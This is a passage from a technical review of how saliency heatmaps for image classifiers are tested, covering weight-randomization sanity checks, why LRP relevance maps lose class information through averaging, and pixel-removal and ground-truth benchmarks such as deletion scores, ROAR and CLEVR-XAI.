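where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patch, σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps, and C is a small constant. For two unrelated noise patterns the covariance is zero. If both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.0009, a common choice for values between 0 and 1, the factor is about 0.009. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given patch averages and no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity. A program that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore get close to the best possible score.

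This matters for the gradient, which in deep ReLU networks varies almost like noise from pixel to pixel. Its large change under randomization may come partly from its dependence on the weights and partly from this noise, and the two effects can't be separated using the similarity score.

Binder and colleagues also got the reverse ranking from another kind of test. Using three ImageNet networks and 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 patches that each heatmap ranked highest. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding patches whose blurring lowered the network's output. This is evidence that guided maps contain useful information about where a network is sensitive, but not that they explain a particular class, because blurring the sharpest details of the only object in a photograph would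 probably lower the score of whichever class the network had chosen.

### What random upper layers leave in place

A faithful heatmap should also stay partly the same in this test. Binder and colleagues consider a network whose upper layers are randomized while its lower layers keep their trained weights. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map must be blank there before and after randomization. When they randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP maps still highlighted features such as the outline of a fish, but not the surface of the lake.

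Strong channels also tend to stay strong. A neuron in the first random layer adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a random weight. Suppose one group of inputs has activations at least K times as large as those in a second group. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it is at most

1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π

where γ is the square root of the number of weak inputs divided by the number of strong ones. With K = 10 and groups of equal size, the probability is about 3%. With 100 weak inputs for every strong one, it rises to 25%. The proof covers a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues support the extension to whole networks with example heatmaps.

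However, the random weight on a strong channel is as likely to be negative as positive, so a faithful map should keep roughly the same prominent places but lose its pattern of signs. This is a reason to compare maps with their signs, as in the eight-pixel example. It also means that high similarity between absolute values is weak evidence of a fault.

Randomizing one layer of a residual network may change even the output only a little, because the skip connection carries much of the signal around the random weights. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. When they randomized one layer near the top, the LRP map also hardly changed. They separated the relevance that had passed through the skip connection from the smaller part that had passed through the random weights, and only the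 smaller part looked different. A completely new map would therefore have misrepresented the network.

These arguments explain why maps can remain partly similar, but a map is still faulty if it stays the same when the class scores have changed completely, or if it looks the same for every class in a trained network.

### When the trained and random networks look at the same thing

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of pictures in the randomization test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, and a typical ImageNet photograph has one object near the middle. Even a random network responds mainly to the digit, since the rest of the picture is blank. The correct map for the trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps look alike because of the picture, even if the method depends on the network.

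They describe this in the language of causal inference. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers use, so it can distort the apparent effect of the network on the heatmap. Their remedy is to include tasks for which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not:

- In one task, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Its guided backpropagation map for an intact digit clearly differed from that of a random network.
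- In another, the pictures contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.
- In the third, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso's group of classes determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy after further training. Its guided map highlighted the espresso, while maps from a random network and from the network before this training highlighted both photographs.

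Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. Their examples refute the claim that guided maps never reflect training, although they judged the differences by eye. The examples are still compatible with Nie and colleagues' explanation, because training on the pairs could have taught the convolutional filters to respond less to baboons. Guided backpropagation would then leave the baboon out without using the upper layers. A sharper test would be to keep the trained convolutional layers, randomize only the classifier, and check whether the espresso remained highlighted.

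The result can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both on three object detectors. They scored the changes in the heatmaps by eye on 15 detections. All four methods got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation and its smoothed version got 1 point, and the other two methods got 5.

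They conclude that the outcome depends more on the network than on the explanation method. But EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for the guided rule to modify, so guided backpropagation reduces to the ordinary gradient there, and its high score can't be credited to the guided rule. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided maps, and the maps' similarity measured by SSIM was high even though the pattern had moved across the picture.

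### Repairs, and what a result supports

Binder and colleagues suggest measuring change only at pixels that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that such corrections are hard to define in general and would make the test less universal if fitted to each network.

Anna Hedström and others propose two repairs in "A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". The first averages heatmaps over several slightly altered copies of the input to reduce the effect of noise on the comparison. The second replaces the similarity measure with a test that randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes. A method that returns noise has no advantage in this test, because its maps are already about as complex as they can be.

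The original test is still useful as a yes-or-no check, as Binder and colleagues recommend. If randomizing the classifier's weights changes the class scores substantially but leaves the heatmap the same, the heatmap can't show how the classifier reached its decision. Anyone running the test should first confirm that the scores changed, and should keep the signs of the heatmap values when comparing maps. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, since random noise also passes. Sensitivity to the weights also doesn't guarantee a stable explanation, because researchers have made heatmaps change while the network's predictions stayed the same.

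### Class activation maps with a random classifier, 2026

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied cascading randomization to their SVD-Fusion CAM and other class activation methods in 2026. They used 60 brain scans and an EfficientNet-B1 trained to identify tumour types, and repeated the test with five sets of random weights. The table gives the average rank correlation, ignoring its sign, between the original map and the map after randomizing only the classifier at the end of the network. The last column shows how often the brightest point of the trained network's map lay inside the tumour, across 859 scans.

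| Method | Correlation after randomizing the classifier | Brightest point in the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 12.2% |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 30.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 23.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 7.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 19.9% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.280 | 43.3% |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 25.4% |

Eigen-CAM had to score 1 because it doesn't use the classifier. LayerCAM's result is more surprising, because it found tumours more often than any other existing method in the comparison, yet its maps hardly changed when the network could no longer tell one tumour from another. The convolutional layers evidently respond to tumours, and LayerCAM shows that response almost regardless of how the classifier uses it.

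A likely reason is that LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero, much as guided backpropagation does. Suppose ten feature maps are equally active, eight in one cell and two in another. If their gradients are random and can have either sign, both cells average zero, but if only the positive gradients remain, the first cell is on average four times as bright as the second, whichever random weights the classifier has. Grad-CAM++, which also drops negative gradients, has the next-highest correlation after LayerCAM.

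When the randomization reached deeper layers, most of the gradient-based methods scored between 0.26 and 0.36, while LayerCAM stayed at about 0.55. The differences at the bottom of the table mean little, because they are smaller than the variation between random draws. Part of the remaining 0.3 may also be chance, since even unrelated maps have an average correlation above zero when the sign is ignored, and the last layer here has only 64 cells. LayerCAM's score may not apply to its usual setting, because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran it on the last convolutional layer, and its designers meant it mainly for earlier ones.

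## Why relevance maps can ignore the class, 2018 to 2022

An image of a zebra next to an elephant should produce different heatmaps for the classes "zebra" and "African elephant". Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, made both maps with layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG-16, but each map highlighted both animals. They used the box rule at the pixels and, everywhere else, the z-plus rule, which passes relevance only through positive contributions.

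They found the same on AlexNet and GoogLeNet. For each ImageNet photograph, they made one map for each of the network's top three classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from its top 100. All four maps looked almost identical, and so did the maps for eight neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. Maps like these can show what stands out in a photograph, but not why the network preferred one class to another.

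### Subtracting a second map

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) had already encountered the problem in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. On GoogLeNet, their map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra. Their method, excitation backpropagation, follows an imaginary walker from a class's output unit down through the network, one layer at a time. The walker chooses the next neuron with a probability proportional to its positive contribution, and a neuron's relevance is the probability that the walker visits it. The step probabilities are the shares used in the z-plus rule, so the two methods are equivalent.

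To fix this, Zhang and colleagues added a "non-elephant" unit, with the elephant unit's weights reversed in sign, and subtracted its relevance from the elephant unit's. Suppose the elephant unit has weights of 3 and −1 on two equally active neurons. Its walker always goes to the first neuron, and the non-elephant walker always goes to the second, so the subtraction gives 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. The program passes these values down in one backward pass and sets any negative values in the finished map to zero. This is the c-MWP method that Selvaraju and colleagues compared with Grad-CAM.

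Gu and colleagues did the subtraction at the pixels instead. Their contrastive LRP is

max(0, R − R′)

where R is the map for the class and R′ is a map for everything else. To make R′, they either spread the same total relevance evenly over all the other classes or used a unit with reversed weights. Conservation gives the two maps the same total, so neither needs rescaling before the subtraction. The contrastive map for "zebra" showed only zebras, even in a photograph of two mixed herds.

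They got less impressive results when they replaced a 9 × 9 patch at each map's brightest point with average pixel values and measured how far the output for the class fell.

| Average drop in the class's output | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
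| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

On VGG-16, subtraction made little difference, and guided backpropagation did best even though its maps barely depend on the class. Evidently, a method can find a sensitive spot without distinguishing between classes.

### How averaging removes the class

Gu and colleagues attributed the similarity of the maps across classes to which ReLUs were active in the forward pass and which positions supplied the maximum in each pooling window. Relevance for every class has to pass through the same active neurons. This limits where relevance can go, but it doesn't explain why each place gets nearly the same share for every class, since the ordinary gradient goes through the same neurons and changes more with the class.

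Sixt and colleagues found that the cause was multiplying the layers' shares together. Under the z-plus rule, one layer's shares form a matrix with a column for each upper neuron and a row for each lower neuron. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. If one upper neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the first of two lower neurons and 30% to the second, and another sends 40% and 60%, the columns are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6).

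If class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and class B with all of it on the second, five layers with these shares give the following:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference in the first value | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 90° |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 33° |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 | 10° |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 | 3° |
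| 4 | (0.5749, 0.4251) | (0.5668, 0.4332) | 0.0081 | 0.9° |
| 5 | (0.57247, 0.42753) | (0.57004, 0.42996) | 0.00243 | 0.3° |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two classes' relevances by 0.3, so both approach (4/7, 3/7), or about (0.571, 0.429). The two maps start with no overlap, but after five layers they are indistinguishable by eye. Every row passes the arithmetic check because its relevances add up to 1.

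The shrinking happens because each neuron's map is a weighted average of the maps of the neurons that feed it. Higher in the network, the maps are averages of averages, so they become more alike. In this two-neuron case, a matrix with columns (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b) multiplies the difference by a − b. Because a and b are shares between 0 and 1, the difference can never grow, and it keeps its size only if each upper neuron sends all its relevance to a different lower neuron.

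The general theorem concerns an infinite product of non-negative matrices A₁A₂A₃… of bounded size. If the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, their product approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column c. This matrix turns any starting relevance into a multiple of c, so the class can change only the scale or sign of the map. The scale disappears when a program rescales the map for display.

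The proof is based on the widest angle between the columns of the product. Columns without negative entries are arrows in the positive quadrant, and together they span a cone. Each new column is a non-negative mix of the old ones, so it stays inside the cone, and the widest angle can't grow. This means its cosine never falls. The cosine must approach 1, because if it levelled off below 1, further mixing would keep multiplying it by a factor above 1 until it passed 1, which is impossible. The only exceptions are the cases the theorem excludes. For example, two non-negative columns at right angles belong to neurons with no inputs in common, so there is nothing to average.

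A real network has a limited number of layers, and its matrices needn't converge, so the theorem doesn't determine how similar the maps will be at the pixels. Sixt and colleagues simulated how fast the products converge, using random matrices of the same sizes as VGG-16's layers. The non-negative products approached a single direction exponentially fast and reached it, to the limit of the computer's precision, after seven multiplications, even when half the entries were zero. The simulation ignored the layout of the image. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because a filter connects only nearby cells. With 1 × 1 filters, separate locations share no inputs, so the averaging happens only among the channels at each location.

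The worked example also shows why contrastive maps look so different from the originals. After five layers, A minus B is (0.00243, −0.00243). When stretched to full brightness, this difference looks the same as the one after one layer, which was more than 100 times as large. Subtraction can recover a trace of the class, but the brightened map doesn't show how small that trace was. Sixt and colleagues conclude that neither contrastive method solves the underlying problem, and they think Zhang and colleagues' version would lose the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

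### Measuring the loss layer by layer

Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments on 200 validation images per network, with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network of four convolutional and two fully connected layers. In the random-class test, they used SSIM to compare the map for the true class with the map for a random one. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods predicted in theory to converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same at every pixel.

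The scores of 0.4 to 0.8 are weaker evidence that the other methods respond to the class, since noise also lowers SSIM.

To see where the information disappears, they introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They fill a chosen layer with random relevance, pass it backward, and repeat this with different random numbers. At each lower layer they compute the cosine between the two results:

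cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the two sets of relevance have the same proportions and differ only in scale. In the worked example, the cosine is 0.84 after one layer and 0.99999 after five. They used five random starts per image, or 1,000 for each network.

The results depended on the rule:

- The z-plus rule was among the fastest to converge. Even in the small CIFAR-10 network, its median cosine was above 0.999999.
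- The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 reached at least 0.99 despite its negative terms. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16, but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier.
- PatternAttribution, which follows directions learned from data, also reached 0.99, though more slowly.
- LRP-0 and a method called DeepLIFT did not converge.

The theorem covers only rules that never produce negative shares, such as the z-plus rule. Sixt and colleagues give no proof for PatternAttribution, only measurements on one set of learned directions. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so no fixed matrix describes them. Nie and colleagues' analysis explains their insensitivity better.

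Negative shares let LRP-0 produce different maps for different classes. If a layer has columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2), each column still adds up to 1, but the layer multiplies the difference between two classes by 3. After five layers the maps are (122, −121) and (−121, 122). They are easy to tell apart, but such large opposing values also make LRP-0 noisy in deep networks. A few negative shares may not be enough to keep the maps distinct. With columns (1.2, −0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), each layer shrinks the difference to 0.7 of its previous size, which is consistent with the result for α = 2 and β = 1.

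DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and others introduced, compares each activation with its value for a reference input, such as a blurred version of the image, and passes the differences backward. It keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, but these can mix because negative relevance becomes positive when multiplied by a negative weight. Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing by letting positive relevance pass only through positive weights, and negative relevance only through negative ones. The theory predicts that both streams should then converge, and they did, although numerical errors spoiled the measurement in the first layers of ResNet-50. This is good support for the theory, because changing the supposed cause produced the predicted effect. Sixt and colleagues suggest that new methods should pass negative relevance backward in a similar way to DeepLIFT.

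Sixt and colleagues also discuss why so few people had noticed the fault. Users can blame the network rather than the method for an odd map, and most pictures in the standard datasets contain objects of only one class. The fault may not matter much in some applications. Signs of Alzheimer's disease, for example, can be small local features spread over the whole brain, with little in the scan that points to another diagnosis.

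### What composite rules restore

LRP's developers already had a partial answer in composite rules, which apply different rules to different layers. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, tested composites that use LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. Some versions added the flat rule at the pixels. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, composite maps from VGG-16 picked out the right animal for each class, while maps that used a single rule throughout hardly changed from one class to the other.

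LRP-0 was one of those single rules, but Sixt and colleagues found that its maps were fairly different from class to class. The noise in these maps may change with the class while the bright areas stay over the same objects, as with the plain gradient.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues also measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box around the object and divided it by the box's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1.

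| Rule | PASCAL VOC 2007, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2 and β = 1, flat at the pixels | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite, z-plus | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| α = 2 and β = 1 throughout | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| Z-plus throughout | 1.49 | 1.61 |

The PASCAL VOC column is better evidence, because many of those photographs contain several kinds of object and the researchers made a map for each one. Switching the top layers from z-plus to LRP-0 raised the score from 1.49 to 2.66. On ImageNet, where each picture has one labelled class, the same switch raised it only from 1.61 to 1.70. A gain in class sensitivity should raise the score more on PASCAL VOC, as happened here, though the two columns also come from different networks.

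Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked whether the networks relied on the objects or the background by covering one or the other with average pixel values. Covering the object lowered the class score more for both networks, especially when the object was small. This suggests that, on average, the networks relied mainly on the objects.

### A fixed pattern on a coarse grid

Sixt and colleagues accept that composite maps from VGG-16 respond to the class, but they argue that only the brightness changes. The cosine measure stays low through the fully connected layers, where the composite uses LRP-0, and starts to rise as soon as the alpha-beta rule applies. They compute the measure separately at each location of the feature maps, so a high value means that the class can still affect a location's total relevance but no longer affects how that relevance is divided among the channels.

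Suppose two cells in the last convolutional layer each split their relevance between their own two pixels, always in the ratio 4 to 3. For "cat", the fully connected layers give the left cell a relevance of 14 and the right cell 7, and for "dog" they give 7 and 14.

| | Left pair of pixels | Right pair of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Map for "cat" | 8 and 6 | 4 and 3 |
| Map for "dog" | 4 and 3 | 8 and 6 |

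The maps correctly show that the left side counted more for "cat" and the right side for "dog". But within each pair, the first pixel is a third brighter than the second, whichever class the user asks about. If the first pixel lies on an ear and the second on fur, the map can't show that the ear counted for "cat" and the fur for "dog". Guided Grad-CAM has a similar weakness. Composite maps are therefore more reliable for showing which animal mattered than for showing which part of it did.

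ResNet-50 is a harder case than VGG-16. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers with separate weights for every position, so LRP-0 can assign different relevance to different places before the averaging begins. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, after global average pooling, so the gradient is the same at every location of the last feature maps. Locations still differ in their activations, as they do in class activation mapping. But the layers just below work on a grid of 7 × 7 cells, and three 3 × 3 filters in a row span seven cells, so a few such layers can mix relevance from across the whole image. This mixing shrinks the differences between locations along with the rest. Sixt and colleagues found that composite rules did not solve the problem on this network.

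### Recipes still in use

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found the z-plus rule more stable than α = 2 and β = 1 on GoogLeNet, a deep network. This favours z-plus in deep networks, where relevance passes through more layers in which it can stop depending on the class. Samek and colleagues suggest z-plus as a default but admit it has "somewhat too low selectivity" for typical image classifiers.

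They also report that z-plus did better than a composite on a network that answers questions about pictures. This is consistent with the theorem, because convergence makes the map independent of the answer the user selects for explanation, but the map can still change with the input. The z-plus shares depend on the activations, which change with the question. A map may therefore highlight the right object for each question yet look the same whether the user selects "blue" or "green" as the answer.

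Composites need more care on networks that end in global average pooling, such as the GoogLeNet in Hägele and colleagues' tumour study. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, from July 2026, describes composites as empirically more faithful than any single rule. The results for VGG-16 and CaffeNet support this, but they don't show that it also holds for networks like ResNet-50.

The gamma rule keeps less negative relevance as γ grows. *Playing the network backward*, a 2026 comparison, tuned LRP on a vision transformer and found that γ = 2 gave the best localization but γ = 0.1 the best faithfulness. Tuning for localization may therefore bring the rule closer to z-plus, which loses the class information. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) guards against this by including the random-class test among the criteria for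 choosing settings, alongside faithfulness, localization, robustness and complexity.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, also treat LRP as a product of matrices whose columns add up to 1, but view it more favourably. They prove that under the alpha-beta rule, the possible range of relevance doesn't depend on the size of the network's weights. They count this as robustness, and say it explains why LRP maps change so little when someone randomizes the weights. Rank-1 convergence is a more specific explanation, because a limit on the size of the values doesn't explain why two classes get the same pattern. The limit is also very loose when β isn't zero. For β = 1 and 16 layers, it allows positive relevance to reach about two billion times the starting amount.

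Grad-CAM maps can also ignore the class. *CASE* (2025) shows nearly identical Grad-CAM maps for different labels on the same image, and measures the problem by how many of the strongest locations two maps share. Grad-CAM uses ordinary gradients, so rank-1 convergence can't be the cause. Perhaps most of the active feature maps respond to the same object, in which case almost any set of weights would highlight it. The paper proposes another contrastive remedy, a version of Grad-CAM designed to pick out features distinctive of the chosen class.

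## Scoring heatmaps by removing pixels and by planting known answers, 2015 to 2026

Randomizing a network's weights or switching classes can expose a faulty heatmap, but neither test can confirm that a map is right, because random noise passes both. Researchers have tried to confirm maps by removing the pixels a map marks and recording how the output changes, or by building images where they already know the location of the evidence.

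### From flipped pixels to scrambled regions

The removal test dates from the 2015 paper on layer-wise relevance propagation, in which Bach and colleagues inverted the pixels of handwritten digits in order of relevance. The class score fell quickly even when they inverted only relevant pixels outside the digit's strokes. So the network was using the gaps in a 3 or a 4, where a test based on the digit's outline would have counted relevance as an error.

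They also tested whether flipping pixels could push the network towards a wrong class. They made a map of each 3 for the class "8" and flipped the pixels with the most negative relevance, after which the network classified some of the 3s as 8s. Turning 4s into 9s worked less well. The score for "9" rose only moderately, and the altered digits looked like noisy blobs on sticks.

Pixels in a photograph have no natural opposite. As Bach and colleagues point out, a grey box hides a flower well but does little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced pixels with random colours:

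1. Divide the photograph into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them by the heatmap.
2. Fill the top region with random colours and record the class score.
3. Continue down the ranking, keeping the earlier changes, until 100 regions (15.7% of the picture) have gone.
4. Average the drop from the original score over all the steps and all the pictures.

They called the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If f(x₀) is the original score and f(xₖ) the score after k of L steps, then for one picture

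AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), summed from k = 0 to L

A higher score is better. On 5,040 pictures from each of three collections, LRP scored highest, followed by the deconvnet and then the gradient. On one collection, gradient maps did worse than removing pixels in a random order. Samek and colleagues didn't test gradient times input, so the result doesn't show that LRP's special rules helped.

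They also counted a small image file as a sign of a good heatmap, because noise compresses badly. LRP's maps of ImageNet pictures averaged 154 kilobytes and gradient maps averaged 177, but a blank map would have scored better than either on this measure.

### The area under a deletion curve

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two scores that many later papers adopted. To compute the deletion score, a program sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a batch at a time, until the picture is blank. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed. A low score is good because it means the probability fell early.

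Suppose two heatmaps of the same picture give these probabilities:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

For heatmap A, the curve has an average height of 0.7 over the first quarter, which contributes 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. The other three quarters add 0.0875, 0.0375 and 0.025, for a total of 0.325. Heatmap A is better on this picture. It also scores better on AOPC, calculated from the same five probabilities, with 0.54 compared with 0.38 for B.

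The insertion score measures the effect of adding pixels instead of removing them. The program starts with a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the sharp pixels in order of importance. Here a large area under the curve is good, because it means a few pixels were enough for the network to recognize the class again.

Average drop, a measure from the Grad-CAM++ paper, needs only one altered copy of each photograph. The program multiplies the photograph by its heatmap, which darkens the areas where the map is dim, and records the fall in the class probability as a share of the original. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25%, and a rise counts as zero. A lower average is better, but a map that is fully bright everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and so gets a perfect 0%.

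Petsiuk and colleagues measured a deletion score of 0.123 and an insertion score of 0.677 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. Their own method did better on both, with 0.108 and 0.727. It applies 8,000 random masks to a picture, one at a time, and adds up the masks, each weighted by the class probability that remains. Because it builds its map by hiding pixels, it has a natural advantage in a test that hides pixels.

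Such scores also can't be compared between networks. All four methods in the study had smaller areas under both the deletion and insertion curves on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, perhaps because VGG-16 gives lower probabilities throughout. A smaller area counts as better for deletion but worse for insertion, so the two scores gave opposite rankings of the networks' maps.

### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

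Deletion and insertion scores can rank methods in opposite orders. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared LRP's epsilon rule with the random-mask method on ImageNet, using black pixels for deletion. LRP tied for the best deletion score, with 0.014 against the random-mask method's 0.044, but its insertion score was worse, at 0.28 against 0.50.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such reversals to how concentrated a map is. A sharp map helps in deletion because the strongest evidence is removed first, while a spread-out map helps in insertion because some secondary evidence is restored along with the main object. The paper rates deletion above insertion because the early steps of deletion stay close to the real picture, whereas insertion from a black canvas starts far from it.

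Sharp maps may succeed in deletion partly because of the pattern of the deleted pixels. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by a map as fine as LRP's scatters black dots over the object, and the dots themselves may lower the class score, besides removing what the network used. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that changing pixels independently of their neighbours can have adversarial effects, in which slight changes swing the output a lot, so they build their own masks from large, soft-edged cells.

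### Pictures unlike anything in training

The main objection to all removal tests is that the network was not trained on photographs with black holes or patches of coloured noise, so its score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Altering an image can also create a new shape that raises the score for the wrong class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region restored on a plain canvas, which a classifier may label as a balloon.

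The simplest refinements change what replaces the removed pixels. Random colours avoid favouring objects that match one fill colour, but noise is itself unusual. Blurring avoids sharp edges, so Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred canvas for insertion. Blurring didn't help with deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, changed the network instead. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), makes the altered pictures normal by training on them:

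1. Make a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Train five times at each share, repeat with larger shares, and compare the accuracy with that after removing random pixels.

If accuracy falls faster than with random removal, the heatmaps marked useful pixels. ROAR worked as intended on artificial data. When a ranking put the informative features last, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed. On photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random order.

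Retraining removes the objection about strange pictures but introduces other problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can learn from the gaps. If a heatmap marks each bird exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize. Accuracy then stays high, so an excellent map gets a bad score.

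Another weakness of ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one the heatmap explains. *GANMEX* (2020) describes it as a better guide to the key features of the dataset than to one particular model. Suppose the original network recognized dogs by the lawn around them. An accurate heatmap would mark the lawn, but a network retrained on images without lawns could learn to use the dogs' faces and lose little accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed.

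Blurry maps also have an advantage in ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. With guided backpropagation or integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, slightly ahead of the paper's own method. Smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. A likely reason is that a network can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the inside of a large missing block.

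*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias of this kind and also finds it in ROAD, a later test that tries to replace pixels so that pictures stay close to the training data. Grad-CAM's good results on either test may therefore come partly from its coarse grid.

### Questions with a known answer

Tests with planted answers change neither the picture nor the network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, by Arras, Osman and Samek, uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object in the scene matters for the answer, and the program that drew the scene supplies that object's exact outline.

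The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones, across 10,000 pictures. The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly, and Arras and colleagues scored the maps for these correct answers in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that lies on the target object, so a map with 8 of its 10 units of relevance on the object scores 0.8. Rank accuracy ignores the amounts and uses only the ranking of the pixels. If the object covers 200 pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the 200 highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object.

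| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The network might have used something other than the target object, so Arras and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions about colour, which can be seen only on the object. The figures changed little, and LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87. On the complex questions, LRP still placed 82% of its relevance on the objects that a question singled out.

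The results for LRP are strong, but each method's figure is for the settings that scored best on the same questions. LRP did best with the z-plus rule in every hidden layer and the box rule at the pixels, and very poorly with the epsilon rule throughout. For integrated gradients, mass accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the reference picture was black instead of the average colour. Someone explaining an ordinary photograph has no planted answer to help choose between such settings.

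Grad-CAM's 0.09 also makes its maps look worse than they were. For the other methods, the researchers could choose how to combine the three colour channels, and squaring the values generally gave the best mass accuracy. If one object pixel has a relevance of 3 and three background pixels have 1 each, half the relevance lies on the object. After squaring, the share is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Grad-CAM has no colour channels to combine, so its values were not squared. Its coarse grid also lowered its scores on small objects. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, its rank accuracy rose to 0.55, compared with 0.73 for LRP. Arras and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the averaging of the gradients.

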